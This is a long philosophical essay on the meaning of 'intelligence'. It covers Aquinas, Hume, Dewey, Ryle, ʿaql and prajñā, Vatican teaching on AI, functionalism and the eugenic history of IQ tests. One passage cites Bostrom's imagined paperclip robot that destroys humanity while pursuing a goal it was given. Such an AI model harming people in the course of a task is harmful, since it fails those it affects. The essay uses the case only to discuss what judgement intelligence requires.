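Aquinas distinguishes intelligence from prudence. In his *Summa Theologiae* (English text at New Advent), he says that "intelligence" properly means the intellect's act of understanding, and that to understand is "simply to apprehend intelligible truth". He contrasts this direct grasp of truth, *intellectus*, with *ratio*, or reasoning, in which a person moves step by step from one thing understood to another.

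Suppose one of the swindler's customers begins to have doubts. She learns that the mine closed in 1974 and uses *ratio* to work out that her dividends can't be coming from sales, since a closed mine produces no tin and the company has nothing else to sell. She also needs *intellectus* to see that each step follows and to recognize, without proof, that a mine can't be both open and closed at the same moment.

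Aquinas compares reasoning (*ratio*) to moving or acquiring something, and understanding (*intellectus*) to being at rest or having it. Reasoning starts from principles that people understand without reasoning, and it returns to those principles to check what it has found. He concludes that the two are operations of one power, since the same nature that moves a thing towards a place also lets it rest there. He thinks angels grasp truth without any steps, whereas human beings have to work it out. In his view, a less perfect intellect needs long chains of reasoning, even though these may now look like the height of intelligence.

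Aquinas's account, which the Vatican has since drawn on in writing about AI, ties intelligence to truth. A thing that produced correct conclusions without grasping that any of them was true would not be intelligent in his sense. The swindler meets this standard because he understands the law and his customers well.

Aquinas would even credit the swindler with some moral knowledge. He thought that a single power, the intellect, both considers truth for its own sake and directs action, and that everyone naturally grasps the first principles of both kinds of thinking. He called the grasp of the practical principles *synderesis*, a habit that he said urges people towards good and murmurs at evil, and he held that nobody errs about them. So the swindler has a working intellect and knows, at the most general level, that he shouldn't live as he does. He lacks prudence because his desires and particular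 judgements have gone wrong. Aquinas therefore allows that a bad man can be intelligent, if intelligence means the power to understand.

Reyes Cárdenas (2023), in *What kind of “intelligence” is Artificial Intelligence*, draws on this tradition to argue against purely functional definitions. He traces the word to Latin roots that together mean "inner reading", which he says Aquinas took as an act of interpretation, and he concludes that intelligence requires a mind that interprets and knows itself. The etymology is doubtful, since modern dictionaries usually trace the word to *inter*, "between", and even a correct etymology would show only what the word used to mean. More convincingly, he points out that researchers who begin by equating intelligence with adaptation have assumed an answer to the question of what intelligence is.

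### Reason as reckoning and as a servant

Long before computers, other philosophers held that reason does not choose our ends. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes called reason "nothing but reckoning", meaning adding and subtracting. Arithmeticians add numbers, and lawyers add laws to facts to find out whether somebody acted wrongly. Hobbes thought our ends come from desire, and he wrote that thoughts are to the desires "as scouts and spies" that find the way to the things desired.

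Hobbes called prudence that uses dishonest means "crooked wisdom", or craft, so he would have disliked the swindler but granted him a kind of wisdom. He also argued that dishonesty tends to be a miscalculation. His imaginary opponent, the Fool, claims that it is reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so is to one's advantage. Hobbes replies that nobody who knew about it would accept such a man as an ally, and that the man cannot reasonably rely on other people's ignorance. A lucky outcome would not make his choice reasonable. Legg and Hutter take the same view of the person who happens to refuse the fatal banknote.

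But this reply depends on the odds, which the swindler has been studying for twenty years. If he has judged them correctly, Hobbes can't fault his reasoning.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that reason discovers truths about the world and about relations between ideas. In his view, a desire doesn't represent the world, so it can't be true or false, and reason can't contradict it. He therefore called reason "the slave of the passions" and wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger.

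Hume allowed that people loosely call a desire unreasonable when it rests on a false belief, or when the person acting on it chooses means that won't work. Neither is true of the swindler, who knows that the mine is worthless and chooses means that work.

Hume thought that people condemn swindlers out of humane feeling, and he would have said that a swindler's fault lies in his feelings, not his reasoning. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagines a "sensible knave" who is honest as a general rule but cheats when he can gain by it. Hume admits that it would be hard to convince a man who thinks the knave's reasoning needs an answer. He adds that knaves tend to grow careless and get caught, and that even the successful ones have given up the enjoyment of a good character for things of little worth.

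Engineers who leave out the goal therefore have respectable philosophical precedents, and the dispute over "intelligence" is partly one that philosophers were already having. But the engineers leave out more than Hume or Hobbes did. The person who reasons still has true or false beliefs in Hume's account and desires that motivate him in Hobbes's, while the performance sense requires only results.

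Some philosophers now defend this further step. In *Is Artificial Intelligence an Intelligence in the True Sense of the Word*, published in a Slovenian theological journal, Žalec (2023) defines intelligence as independent problem solving. His main opponent is the psychiatrist and philosopher Thomas Fuchs, who holds that only living, aware beings can be intelligent. Fuchs argues that the person using a computer solves the problems, not the computer, because nothing is a problem for a computer.

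Žalec agrees that a computer has no problems of its own, but argues that it can still solve problems. He accepts that human intelligence involves insight and awareness, but objects that Fuchs assumes, without argument, that all intelligence does. The objection seems fair. The word "independent" is a weakness in Žalec's own definition. He follows the philosopher Tobias Müller, who says that the word changes its meaning when people apply it to machines. A living thing acts of its own accord, whereas a machine looks for new patterns in data that engineers have chosen for it.

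Žalec and Fuchs would both call the swindler intelligent, because he is alive and aware and solves his own problems. Fuchs requires more than performance for intelligence, but he does not require good ends. Two people can therefore agree that intelligence is more than performance and still disagree about whether the swindler has it.

### Revising ends, and acting intelligently

The pragmatists, including the American philosopher John Dewey, judged ideas by the difference they make in experience. Critics accused them of reducing intelligence to a tool for getting what one already wants. Dewey answered in *The Need for A Recovery of Philosophy* (1917) that the function of mind is "to project new and more complex ends". He thought that action serving a fixed end may become very efficient but has no other merit, and he called such action mechanical, even when the end was the will of God.

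Dewey understood knowing as a part of acting. A person foresees where events are heading, acts to bring about some consequences and avert others, and learns from the results how good that foresight was. Aims can also change in the process. A father who takes a second job to buy his children better presents may discover that they miss his company. If he responds by taking a third job, he is pursuing his original aim efficiently but, in Dewey's sense, unintelligently, because he hasn't revised it in light of what he learned.

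The swindler is inventive about his pitches, but he has had the same aim for twenty years and has never asked whether it was worth having. Dewey would call him efficient. A swindler who revises his ends and becomes worse is a harder case. He might tire of money, discover that he likes being obeyed, and found a cult. His new end is certainly more complex. Dewey's essay praises action that is generous and enriches life, but it gives no clear test that would rule out the cult.

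In *Democracy and Education*, published a year earlier, Dewey comes closer to a standard for ends. He says that the members of a criminal band share few interests beyond plunder, and that this interest cuts them off from other groups. A life of fraud has the same fault, because the swindler can't deal openly with the people he depends on. This gives Dewey such a standard, although a critic could say that he has taken a moral ideal of open, shared life and called it intelligence.

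Dewey also counted habits and emotions as part of intelligence, and denied that it was the "faculty of intellect" honoured in textbooks. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) attacked the idea of an inner faculty more systematically in *The Concept of Mind*. He argued that philosophers since Descartes had wrongly pictured the mind as a private world hidden behind the body's behaviour, a picture he mocked as "the Ghost in the Machine". He compared them to a foreigner at a cricket match who has seen the bowlers and the batsmen and asks whose job it is to supply the team spirit. Team spirit is the keenness with which the players do their jobs, rather than a further job.

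Ryle thought of intelligence in a similar way. In his view, the swindler's intelligence lies in how he handles his customers, and doesn't require a second, hidden performance behind the talk. In his paper on knowing how, Ryle opposed the doctrine that doing things is never itself an exercise of intelligence and only becomes intelligent when an act of theorising guides it. If the swindler's sales talk were intelligent only because he had first considered the rules of selling, he would face a regress. He could consider those rules well or badly, so he would first have to think intelligently about how to consider them, and so on without end, and he could never start selling.

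But Ryle did not think good results were enough for intelligence. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a trained circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, yet people don't call either intelligent. An intelligent person applies standards as well as meeting them, which includes noticing and correcting mistakes. The swindler does this all the time, for example when he sees that a customer has become suspicious and changes his pitch. A recording of his best pitch might sell as many shares for a week, but it couldn't respond to a customer's suspicion.

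Ryle therefore only partly supports either side. Like the engineers, he looks at performance instead of a hidden inner process, but he also cares how the performance comes about. Chollet's emphasis on learning is a little closer to his view. In *Gilbert Ryle*, Dougherty describes the resulting view of the human mind as neither immaterial nor mechanical.

In a later essay, Ryle asked why it sounds absurd to say that one has forgotten the difference between right and wrong. People forget their Latin, and a retired swindler might lose his skill at deceiving people by telephone, but he couldn't plead in court that he had forgotten that fraud was wrong. Ryle argued that knowing right from wrong involves caring about it, and that ceasing to care is not forgetting. He would call the swindler intelligent, but he thought moral knowledge required more than skill. Aristotle had already remarked that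 practical wisdom, unlike a merely reasoned state, can't be forgotten.

### ʿAql and prajñā

Aquinas noticed that some works translated from Arabic called angels "intelligences". The Arabic word was *ʿaql*, which translators usually render as "intellect" or "reason". Its root also means to tether, as one hobbles a camel. The tenth-century philosopher al-Farabi distinguished six uses of the word in his *Letter on the Intellect*, beginning with ordinary speech. People credit a man with *ʿaql*, he says, when he is good at working out what he ought to do. They hesitate to use the word for someone who is just as good at working out how to do evil, and prefer to call him cunning. Al-Farabi compares this everyday use to Aristotle's practical wisdom.

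Other uses of the word had more to do with truth than with conduct. Ibn Sina (Avicenna) held that people receive what they understand from an "active intellect" that exists apart from any human mind. In New Advent's version of the *Summa*, Aquinas reports that on this view the human intellect stores nothing. Someone who returns to a theorem she understood yesterday has to receive it again, and her knowledge of it is an acquired readiness to do so. Aquinas disagreed because he thought the intellect could retain what it had learned, but presumably neither account makes understanding a theorem depend on good conduct.

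The theologian al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, distinguished four senses of *ʿaql*. It could mean the inborn capacity that separates people from animals, knowledge of self-evident truths, what people learn from experience, or the power to foresee the consequences of one's actions and master the appetite for immediate pleasure. A swindler can be patient and plan months ahead, but he does not plan for the next life, which al-Ghazali counted among the consequences.

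Buddhist writers distinguish worldly cleverness from *prajñā* (*paññā* in Pali), which is insight into the true nature of things as impermanent, unsatisfying and without a lasting self. They regard this insight as liberating because someone who has it stops craving things that can't satisfy. In the *Path of Purification*, the fifth-century scholar Buddhaghosa explained it by imagining three people looking at a heap of coins. A child sees only that the coins are patterned and round, while a villager also knows that people value them. Buddhaghosa compares *paññā* to the knowledge of the third person, a money-changer, who can also tell which coins are genuine.

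The swindler could tell good coins from bad as well as any money-changer, but he hasn't seen that money won't satisfy him for long, and he exploits other people's craving to feed his own. Buddhaghosa also ties *paññā* to a wholesome state of mind, so skill at fraud can't count as *paññā*, however much accurate knowledge it involves. Learning alone doesn't produce the liberating form of *paññā* either. A scholar could pass any examination on impermanence and still crave as before. Buddhist texts distinguish understanding gained by hearing a teaching or thinking it through from understanding gained through meditative practice.

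Deceiving people does not by itself show that someone lacks wisdom. In a parable from the *Lotus Sutra*, a father whose house is on fire gets his children outside by promising them toy carts that aren't there. The sutra defends his trick as an example of skilful means. Like a swindler, he persuades his listeners by saying false things, but he does it to save their lives.

The table sets out what each thinker requires. "No" means that a person could have the quality without it.

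| Thinker and quality | Grasp of truth | Judgement of ends | Moral character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle, cleverness | About means only | No | No |
| Aristotle, practical wisdom | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aquinas, intellect | Yes | Most general principles only | No |
| Aquinas, complete prudence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hobbes, reason | Correct reckoning | No | No |
| Hume, reason | Yes | No | No |
| Dewey, intelligence | Yes, tested in action | Yes | In part |
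| Ryle, intelligence | Knowing how to get things right | No | No |
| Žalec, intelligence | No | No | No |
| Al-Farabi, everyday *ʿaql* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Buddhaghosa, *paññā* | Yes | Yes | Yes |

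## Why does the Catholic Church say the word misleads when applied to AI?

The Catholic Church still holds Aquinas's view that intelligence is a grasp of truth, and it has used this view to object to how people talk about machines. In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence approved by Pope Francis. It repeated his remark from a year earlier that the very use of the word "intelligence" for AI "can prove misleading". His successor, Pope Leo XIV (2026), made a similar objection in *Magnifica Humanitas*, which has more authority than the note because it is an encyclical, a letter in which a pope sets out Church teaching.

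Imagine a woman who has interpreted for witnesses in criminal courts for thirty years. A program now does the same work faster and with fewer mistakes. Then she has a stroke and can't interpret any more. Someone who dislikes hearing the program called intelligent might be making any of three claims:

- The word means one thing when people use it of the program and another when they use it of her.
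- The program doesn't understand the witnesses, and has no conscience about what happens to them.
- If people treat her intelligence and the program's as the same thing, they may decide that since her stroke she is worth less than it is.

Neither the Vatican nor Leo separates these claims, although each claim needs its own support. For example, a person could believe that the program understands every word and still worry about what will happen to the interpreter.

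### A faculty of the whole person

The Vatican starts from the same Dartmouth description of AI as the engineers did. It observes that engineers judge a system by its responses, regardless of how it produces them, which accurately describes the sense of "intelligence" as task performance.

In the Vatican's view, human intelligence belongs to the whole person. It includes the two operations that Aquinas distinguished, reasoning and the direct grasp of truth, but also depends on having a body and a history. People learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset, and they learn with and through one another. A craftsman uses his intelligence when he sees a form in raw material that nobody else can see, and so does a friend who knows the right word to say. The interpreter knows from her own life how it feels to be ashamed in front of strangers, which may help her find the word a witness is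 struggling for.

The Vatican also thinks that intelligence is directed towards truth and goodness, and that in its fullest sense it includes enjoying them. It quotes the French poet Paul Claudel, who wrote that "intelligence is nothing without delight".

The Vatican writes that true intelligence is shaped by divine love. This is a very high standard, and a telephone swindler does not meet it. But the Vatican also writes that rational capacity is part of human nature whether people use it well or badly, so the swindler still has that capacity. Most people fall short of the ideal, as a machine may well do, so only the capacity itself can distinguish human beings from machines.

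In a footnote, the Vatican still accepts "artificial intelligence" as a technical term for the technology and the field of study. But it asks readers to think of AI as a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it.

The claim that the word has two senses is well supported by the ways in which engineers and philosophers have used it.

### "They do not understand what they produce"

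The two senses of "intelligence" leave open whether a machine could be intelligent in both, just as the two senses of "funny" leave open whether an odd person is also amusing. To show that the program doesn't understand the witnesses, someone has to explain what understanding requires and give evidence that the program lacks it.

The Vatican is less consistent about what AI could become than about the word "intelligence". It writes that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, as if a later system might. But in a footnote it says that even if a future AGI appeared truly intelligent, it "would still remain functional in nature". If so, no performance could ever count as evidence of understanding. A philosopher could make this true by definition, but then we would learn nothing about machines from it. The Vatican has a more substantial reason available, since it attributes the intellect's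 higher powers to a soul that transcends the material world. That would support the footnote, but only for readers who believe in such a soul and are sure that no machine could have one.

Leo's version appears in the encyclical's third chapter, *Technology and Dominance*, in a passage that Arab News' *AI is no match for the marvels of humanity* calls its most provocative. He writes that AI systems have no body, feel no joy or pain, and have no moral conscience, since they don't judge good and evil or bear responsibility for consequences. He says they can simulate understanding, "but they do not understand what they produce", because they lack the emotional, relational and spiritual perspective through which people grow in wisdom.

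Just before this, Leo warns that any statement about AI may soon be out of date. He adds that even the designers have a limited understanding of how their systems work, and that the systems' internal representations and computations are currently unknown. If so, it is hard to be confident that the systems understand nothing.

Leo could answer that we know some things about these systems without looking inside them, such as that the interpreting program has never had a childhood or broken a leg. But it is harder to tell whether the program feels anything, and concluding that it doesn't understand because it has no body requires the further premise that nothing without a body can understand.

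The premise that understanding needs a body is awkward for a Catholic, because Aquinas thought that angels have no bodies and understand better than we do. In *What the Vatican gets right, and wrong, about AI* (Engelsberg Ideas), Joshua Treviño, an Orthodox Christian, complains that the Church's recent documents leave out angels and demons, which Christians have always recognized as non-human intelligences. The Church can reply that only *human* understanding needs a body, and the Vatican does speak only of the human spirit's "normal mode of knowledge". But then a machine's lack of a body shows only that it wouldn't understand in the way we do, and it might still understand in some other way.

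Leo also writes that AI systems are more "cultivated" than "built", because developers create a framework within which "the intelligence 'grows'". He puts "grows" in quotation marks but not "intelligence", though he warns readers about the word "intelligence" a few lines later. A translator may have introduced the word here, since in the Italian text, as the Jesuit priest Antonio Spadaro (2026) quotes it in *Magnifica e ferita*, what grows is "l'IA", the AI. Still, the passage shows how easily even people who are wary of the word can fall back on it.

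Spadaro says that a neural network is not alive, but that its makers arrange the conditions and then wait for a result they haven't designed, like a sower who answers for what he sows without controlling what comes up. If he is right, the fact that programmers never put understanding into a program doesn't show that it has none, since they didn't put in most of its other abilities one by one either. Leo replies that what we call learning in machines is statistical adaptation without inner growth, which may be true but is the point in dispute.

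Functionalists in the philosophy of mind dispute this directly because they define a mental capacity by what it does. By analogy, a plastic heart that pumps a patient's blood really pumps it. Suppose the program detects that a witness has used a dialect word that can mean either "brother" or "cousin", determines that the alibi depends on which he meant, and asks him. If it does this sort of thing reliably, in cases unlike any it has handled before, a functionalist would doubt that understanding requires anything more.

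The Vatican has two objections to judging intelligence in this way, one stronger than the other. The first is that the Turing test covers only certain intellectual tasks and leaves out emotion, creativity, and moral and religious feeling. A functionalist can answer this by asking for a broader test. The second is that such tests ignore how a system arrives at its answers. A careful functionalist can partly agree, because what a capacity does includes its role inside the system. A program that looked up every reply in an enormous table would be organized quite differently from the interpreter.

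But the Vatican can reply that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anything wet, and a simulation of understanding may likewise not understand anything. The functionalist has to show that understanding is more like pumping, which a machine can really do, than like rain. The Vatican has to say what the interpreter's grasp of the truth adds to everything she can do with it, and how we know that she has it and the program doesn't. Neither side can settle this by pointing out that "intelligence" has two senses.

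Some Catholics are more cautious in what they claim about machines. Thomas Banchoff, writing in Commonweal in 2025, finds the Vatican's distinction between human and artificial intelligence convincing for now. He thinks people are relying on faith when they believe that the brain's physical operations alone produce intelligence, or that computers might become conscious. But he allows that if scientists one day explain consciousness and free will in material terms and reproduce them in machines, the distinction may disappear. He is also unsure whether the Vatican's claim that AI cannot have real empathy will hold in the future.

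At the Vatican presentation of the encyclical, Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic distinguished questions for scientists from questions for religion and philosophy, according to Aleteia's *What did Anthropic cofounder say at the encyclical presentation?* (2026). Whether the program understands seems to be partly a question of each kind. Researchers can investigate whether it keeps track of who stabbed whom in a witness's story, but whether keeping track amounts to understanding the story is a philosophical question.

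Other critics think Leo misjudged AI's potential. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* calls the encyclical dated and says that Leo fails to take transformative AI seriously. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *RTMH*, similarly argues that Leo doesn't grasp what AI could become and so addresses only relatively mundane dangers. Both criticisms concern future capability, so even if they are correct, they don't refute the claim that machines don't understand. The Vatican doesn't infer from that claim that AI is harmless, and it warns that people's control over increasingly independent systems may diminish.

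### Valuing people by what they produce

The Vatican's moral worry is that people who equate human intelligence too closely with AI may come to value one another for the work they can do. Its argument seems to be roughly that people get used to judging machines by their results, call what they are judging "intelligence", and think of human intelligence as the same thing. On this account, they then begin to judge human beings by results too, and those who produce little, such as an unborn child, an unconscious patient or an old person in pain, come to seem worth less.

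The Vatican calls this outlook "functionalist", a word it also uses for the theory that the mind is nothing more than its functions. But the outlook is about what makes people valuable, which is a separate question from what minds are. A philosopher who believes that understanding is a matter of function can consistently believe that every human being has equal worth, and that the interpreter shouldn't be treated as replaceable even if her mind is a kind of program.

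So the argument has to be about psychology rather than logic. The claim is that people who use one word for both kinds of intelligence will tend to move from one view to the other. That is plausible, but it needs evidence of how people behave. The Vatican gives none, although it claims only that there is a risk.

There is evidence that people valued one another by output long before computers existed. Engelsberg Ideas recounts a letter from 1 BC in which a man named Hilarion told his pregnant wife in Egypt to keep the baby if it was a boy and "cast it out" if it was a girl. Daughters needed upkeep and a dowry, and parents in the Roman world often left unwanted babies outside to die. Treviño uses the letter to show how old and terrible this way of valuing people is. The letter also shows that talk about intelligent machines can't be its main cause, though such talk could revive it or make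 it respectable.

Leo puts less weight on the word. In *Technology and Dominance* he warns that people may be judged mainly by "the outcomes they produce", but he blames this on technical progress outpacing moral and social progress. He also criticizes people who make intelligence the measure of everything, at the expense of affection, will and relationships. That criticism would apply even to a society that always used the word "intelligence" carefully. Its members might agree that the program has only the engineers' sort of intelligence and that the interpreter had the richer sort, and still lose interest in her after a stroke took it away.

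The Vatican's defense of the interpreter's worth therefore rests on its belief that her worth never depended on her abilities. It says that people have an inherent dignity because God created them in his image, and that they keep it even when they can't use their abilities. Leo likewise devotes a section of the encyclical to the equal dignity of all human beings. If they are right, the interpreter is worth no less than before, even if the program turns out to understand everything.

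### Three readings of the image of God

According to Genesis, God created human beings in his own image, but the text doesn't explain what that image is. The theologian and computer scientist Noreen Herzfeld, who co-edited a book on AI by a Vatican research group, has sorted the modern answers into three kinds. The image may be a capacity people share with God, a task he has given them, or a relationship with him and with one another. She also noticed that AI researchers have had much the same three ideas in trying to make something in our own image. The Vatican uses all three answers about God's image without choosing among them.

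Augustine thought the image of God was the capacity that makes people superior to animals, which he said could be called reason, mind, intelligence or some more suitable name. A machine that outperforms people is most troubling on this reading. If the image is the power to work things out, and the machine has more of that power, then it would appear to be more like God than we are. The interpreter would also have become less like God when she had her stroke. To avoid both conclusions, a Catholic has to say that the image is a deeper power, which the interpreter keeps even when she can't use it and which no level of performance would prove a machine has. This reading therefore depends on the disputed claim that machines don't understand.

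The task comes from a later passage in Genesis, in which God puts people in a garden to "till" and "keep" it. The Vatican takes this to mean that people should use their intelligence to care for creation. On this reading, even a machine that managed forests and fisheries better than any government would not take over the human role, because God gave that role to people regardless of who performs it best. Similarly, a babysitter may be much better with children than their father, but she doesn't become their father. He would be foolish to refuse her help, but he would be neglecting the children if he left everything to her. The weakness of this reading is that some people can't do the task at all, so anyone who found the image of God in useful work alone would again be valuing people by their output.

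On the remaining reading, people bear God's image by being made for love and friendship with him and with each other. The Vatican quotes Saint Paul, who wrote that if he understood all mysteries but had no love, he would be nothing. Performance doesn't matter on this reading, so the interpreter is as close to God as ever when she is lying in hospital and her brother comes to sit with her, and the program's speed doesn't bring it any closer. The theologian Marius Dorobantu, who favours a relational reading, has argued that an AI could reach human-level intelligence without being at all humanlike.

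But a relational reading raises the question of which relationships count. Alexander Filipović, in *Antiqua et nova*, a commentary on the Vatican's note, objects that people have always used tools to approach truth, and that their relations with machines already change how they see themselves and the world. He thinks a relational account of intelligence should include these relations too. He doesn't claim that a machine could bear the image of God. But a theologian who wanted to rule that out would have to explain why a machine could never love anyone or be loved by God. It wouldn't be enough to say that a machine isn't human, since angels aren't human either.

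### Does human worth need God?

The philosopher Edward Harcourt, in *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, published by Oxford's AI ethics institute, agrees with much of what Leo says but doesn't agree that it needs theology. He doubts that people and AI share a single feature called intelligence. His example is a robot imagined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which destroys humanity because someone has told it to make paperclips. Harcourt calls the robot "super stupid" because it can't judge what is worth doing. In his view, it has what Aristotle would have called cleverness, the kind of intelligence a recovering alcoholic uses to break out of a rehabilitation centre and get to the off-licence.

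Harcourt considers the objection that intelligence doesn't depend on what a thing is made of, so an advanced enough chip could have it. He replies that this misses the point, because people matter to one another in ways that have nothing to do with their cognitive powers. He says that dementia is a tragedy rather than a technical failure, and that a dead human being has a powerful presence, while a robot that has stopped working is rubbish.

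This is a good answer to whether the interpreter still matters, but it doesn't address whether a chip could be intelligent, and Harcourt moves rather quickly from one question to the other. Someone could accept everything he says about dementia and still believe that machines will one day judge what is worth doing.

Harcourt's positive account draws on the philosopher Cora Diamond, who pointed out that people don't regard one another as food. She argued that this can't just be because killing is wrong, since they don't eat people who are already dead. People also give each other names instead of numbers and treat dead bodies with solemnity. Harcourt thinks our specialness to one another lies in these "modes of response", which he regards as part of our biology. In his view, the belief that God made us in his image is one of several attempts to put that specialness into words.

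If Harcourt is right, an atheist has as much reason as the Pope to sit with the interpreter. But people have not always extended these modes of response to everyone. Hilarion doesn't seem to have thought of a daughter as someone who would need a name. A Christian can say that she would have borne God's image whatever her father felt. Harcourt accepts that hostile ideologies can weaken our recognition of each other, so he can say that custom had suppressed a response Hilarion was born with. He would then have to explain why the inborn response should count for more than the response that replaced it.

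## Is the engineering sense free of value judgements?

The Vatican accepts "artificial intelligence" as a technical term but objects when people take it to mean more. Other critics, mostly philosophers and AI ethics researchers, doubt that the technical term was ever neutral. They point out that somebody has to decide which tasks count as intelligent before anyone can measure how well a machine does them, and that psychologists who made such decisions about human beings often wanted to show who deserved higher status. The critics are right that engineers make value judgements when they choose what to measure, but those judgements don't necessarily make the measurements biased or untrue.

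### How intelligence became a score

In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), the English scientist Francis Galton argued that people inherit their mental ability and that it determines how well they do in life. Earlier researchers had tried to rank races by measuring skulls, but the evidence hadn't supported their rankings. Galton set out to measure ability more directly. The philosopher Stephen Cave (2020) points out in *The Problem with Intelligence* that the word "intelligence" was still uncommon in English at the time. It spread along with eugenics, Galton's name for trying to improve human stock by influencing who has children.

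In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon devised a test of short, varied tasks to find children who were so far behind at school that they needed special teaching. Binet didn't design it to rank the rest of the class. He used the results to give a child a "mental age", so a seven-year-old who could do only what most five-year-olds can do had a mental age of five.

Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford, did want a ranking. In 1916 he published an expanded version of the test and popularized the intelligence quotient, or IQ, which at first meant a child's mental age divided by his actual age and multiplied by 100. By this formula, the seven-year-old had an IQ of 71. Binet saw such a result as a reason to give the child more help, while Terman took it to show how much ability the child was born with. Terman also worried that people he considered inferior were having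 too many children.

The British psychologist Charles Spearman gave some mathematical support to the idea of a single ability. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look different. In 1904 Spearman proposed that a general factor, *g*, underlies performance on all of them. Psychologists now describe *g* as the variance that the tests share, meaning the part of the differences in people's scores that is common to all the tests.

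Suppose a thousand children take tests of vocabulary, puzzles and repeating digits. The correlations between their scores (0 means that one score is no help in predicting the other, and 1 means that it predicts it perfectly) are as follows:

- vocabulary and puzzles, 0.56
- vocabulary and digits, 0.48
- puzzles and digits, 0.42

A single hidden factor would account for all three figures if it correlated with vocabulary at 0.8, with puzzles at 0.7 and with digits at 0.6, because 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Squaring each test's correlation with the factor gives the share of that test's variation associated with it, which is 64, 49 and 36 per cent respectively, or about half on average. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2022) reports a similar figure for real tests, where researchers attribute up to nearly half of the variance in IQ scores to *g*.

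The arithmetic doesn't show what the hidden factor is, or even that there is one. It might be the quality of the children's schools. Or the scores might go together without a single cause, because a large vocabulary helps children follow the puzzle instructions, and practice at puzzles helps them concentrate on the digits. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) describes a cautious use of *g* as shorthand for the fact that the scores go together, without claiming that *g* causes anything. Many later psychologists gave up the idea of a single capacity, as *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) recounts.

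In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take this as a worry about how much the tests leave out, though it sounds like a stipulative definition, since researchers had set aside most of what people mean by "intelligence" and kept whatever a test could measure. Even if intelligence is only what the tests test, anyone who wants to use the scores to choose a child's school still has to show that the scores are a good guide to that choice.

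### Who should be in charge

Cave is mainly interested in what people have used the idea of intelligence for. Aristotle denied that cleverness makes a person wise, but he also wrote in the *Politics* that some people are born to rule and others to be ruled, and that rulers have a greater share of reason. He thought men generally had more of it than women, and that anyone who lacked it was a slave by nature. For most of the next two thousand years, Europeans cared more about piety and inherited right than about intelligence. Cave argues that Aristotle's argument became attractive again from the seventeenth century, when republicans wanted talented rulers instead of hereditary ones and colonial powers wanted a justification for conquest.

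By the twentieth century, people could cite test scores to support the argument. During the First World War, psychologists tested 1.75 million American recruits. In 1923, Carl Brigham of Princeton used the results to rank what he took to be the races of America, with "Nordic" people at the top and Black Americans at the bottom. His work contributed to much stricter immigration laws, which kept out many Jews from eastern and central Europe as the Nazis were gaining strength. Brigham later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless.

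This history helps to explain why people so readily accept that the more intelligent should guide the less intelligent. It also contains an early case of equivocation. Aristotle's claim was false, but it was at least about the richer sense of intelligence, since he thought that masters were better at deliberating. Brigham had only the scores from a set of short tests, and he treated them as a measure of what whole peoples were worth to the country. (Whether measured ability has any bearing on moral worth is a separate question.)

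Cave suspects that the old associations still influence how people think about AI. He cites a 2014 article in which Stephen Hawking and three other scientists claimed that everything civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence. Cave replies that earlier generations would have given much of the credit to hard work and moral virtue, and he quotes the psychologist Ian Deary as saying that intelligence tests don't measure wisdom, creativity or altruism. The scientists could answer that they meant intelligence in a wider sense than the tests measure, but then progress on AI benchmarks is weaker evidence that machines will soon supply more of it.

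Cave also offers an explanation for why affluent white men have been the loudest voices on the dangers of superintelligence, a machine intellect far beyond any human one. Men like them have long justified their position by claiming to be more intelligent than other people, so they have the most to lose if machines become more intelligent than they are. This may be why they worry, but it has no bearing on whether their worry is justified.

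Cave doesn't claim that the history discredits psychology or AI. He takes no side on the science of general intelligence, says that its misuse doesn't cast doubt on all mental testing, and calls the idea of abandoning the word "intelligence" quixotic.

### A definition from the *Wall Street Journal*

In 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and his colleagues at Microsoft published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a paper about OpenAI's model GPT-4. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the Microsoft paper showed that GPT-4 could solve new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. The researchers called this a sign of general intelligence. According to *The General Intelligence of Robots* (2024), a blog post, they took their definition of intelligence from "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", a statement published in the *Wall Street Journal* in December 1994.

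Linda Gottfredson, a professor of educational psychology, had drafted the statement, which described intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas and learning quickly. This definition doesn't mention race, but Gottfredson was responding to criticism of Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray's book *The Bell Curve*, published earlier that year, and the people who signed her statement also defended the book's controversial claims about race and intelligence.

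Bubeck quoted the same definition in a talk on GPT-4, and members of a hostile online forum objected to its source. One member posted background on it, preserved in *r/SneerClub archives*. Gottfredson had sent the statement to 131 researchers, of whom 52 signed, 48 refused and 31 didn't reply. According to the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil rights organization, 20 of the signatories had received money from the Pioneer Fund, which has a long history of supporting research on race and eugenics.

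The Microsoft researchers could have listed the same abilities without citing the statement, and their findings about GPT-4 would have been the same. Their case doesn't depend on any claim about race, and quoting a bland list of abilities is no evidence that they agreed with the rest of the statement.

The citation gave the definition some authority by suggesting that experts had settled what intelligence is. But only 40 per cent of the experts Gottfredson approached had signed the statement, though some of the others may have objected to its claims about race rather than its definition. Citing it was also careless. A Black reader could reasonably wonder whether the researchers had read the rest of the statement and, if so, why they thought it didn't matter.

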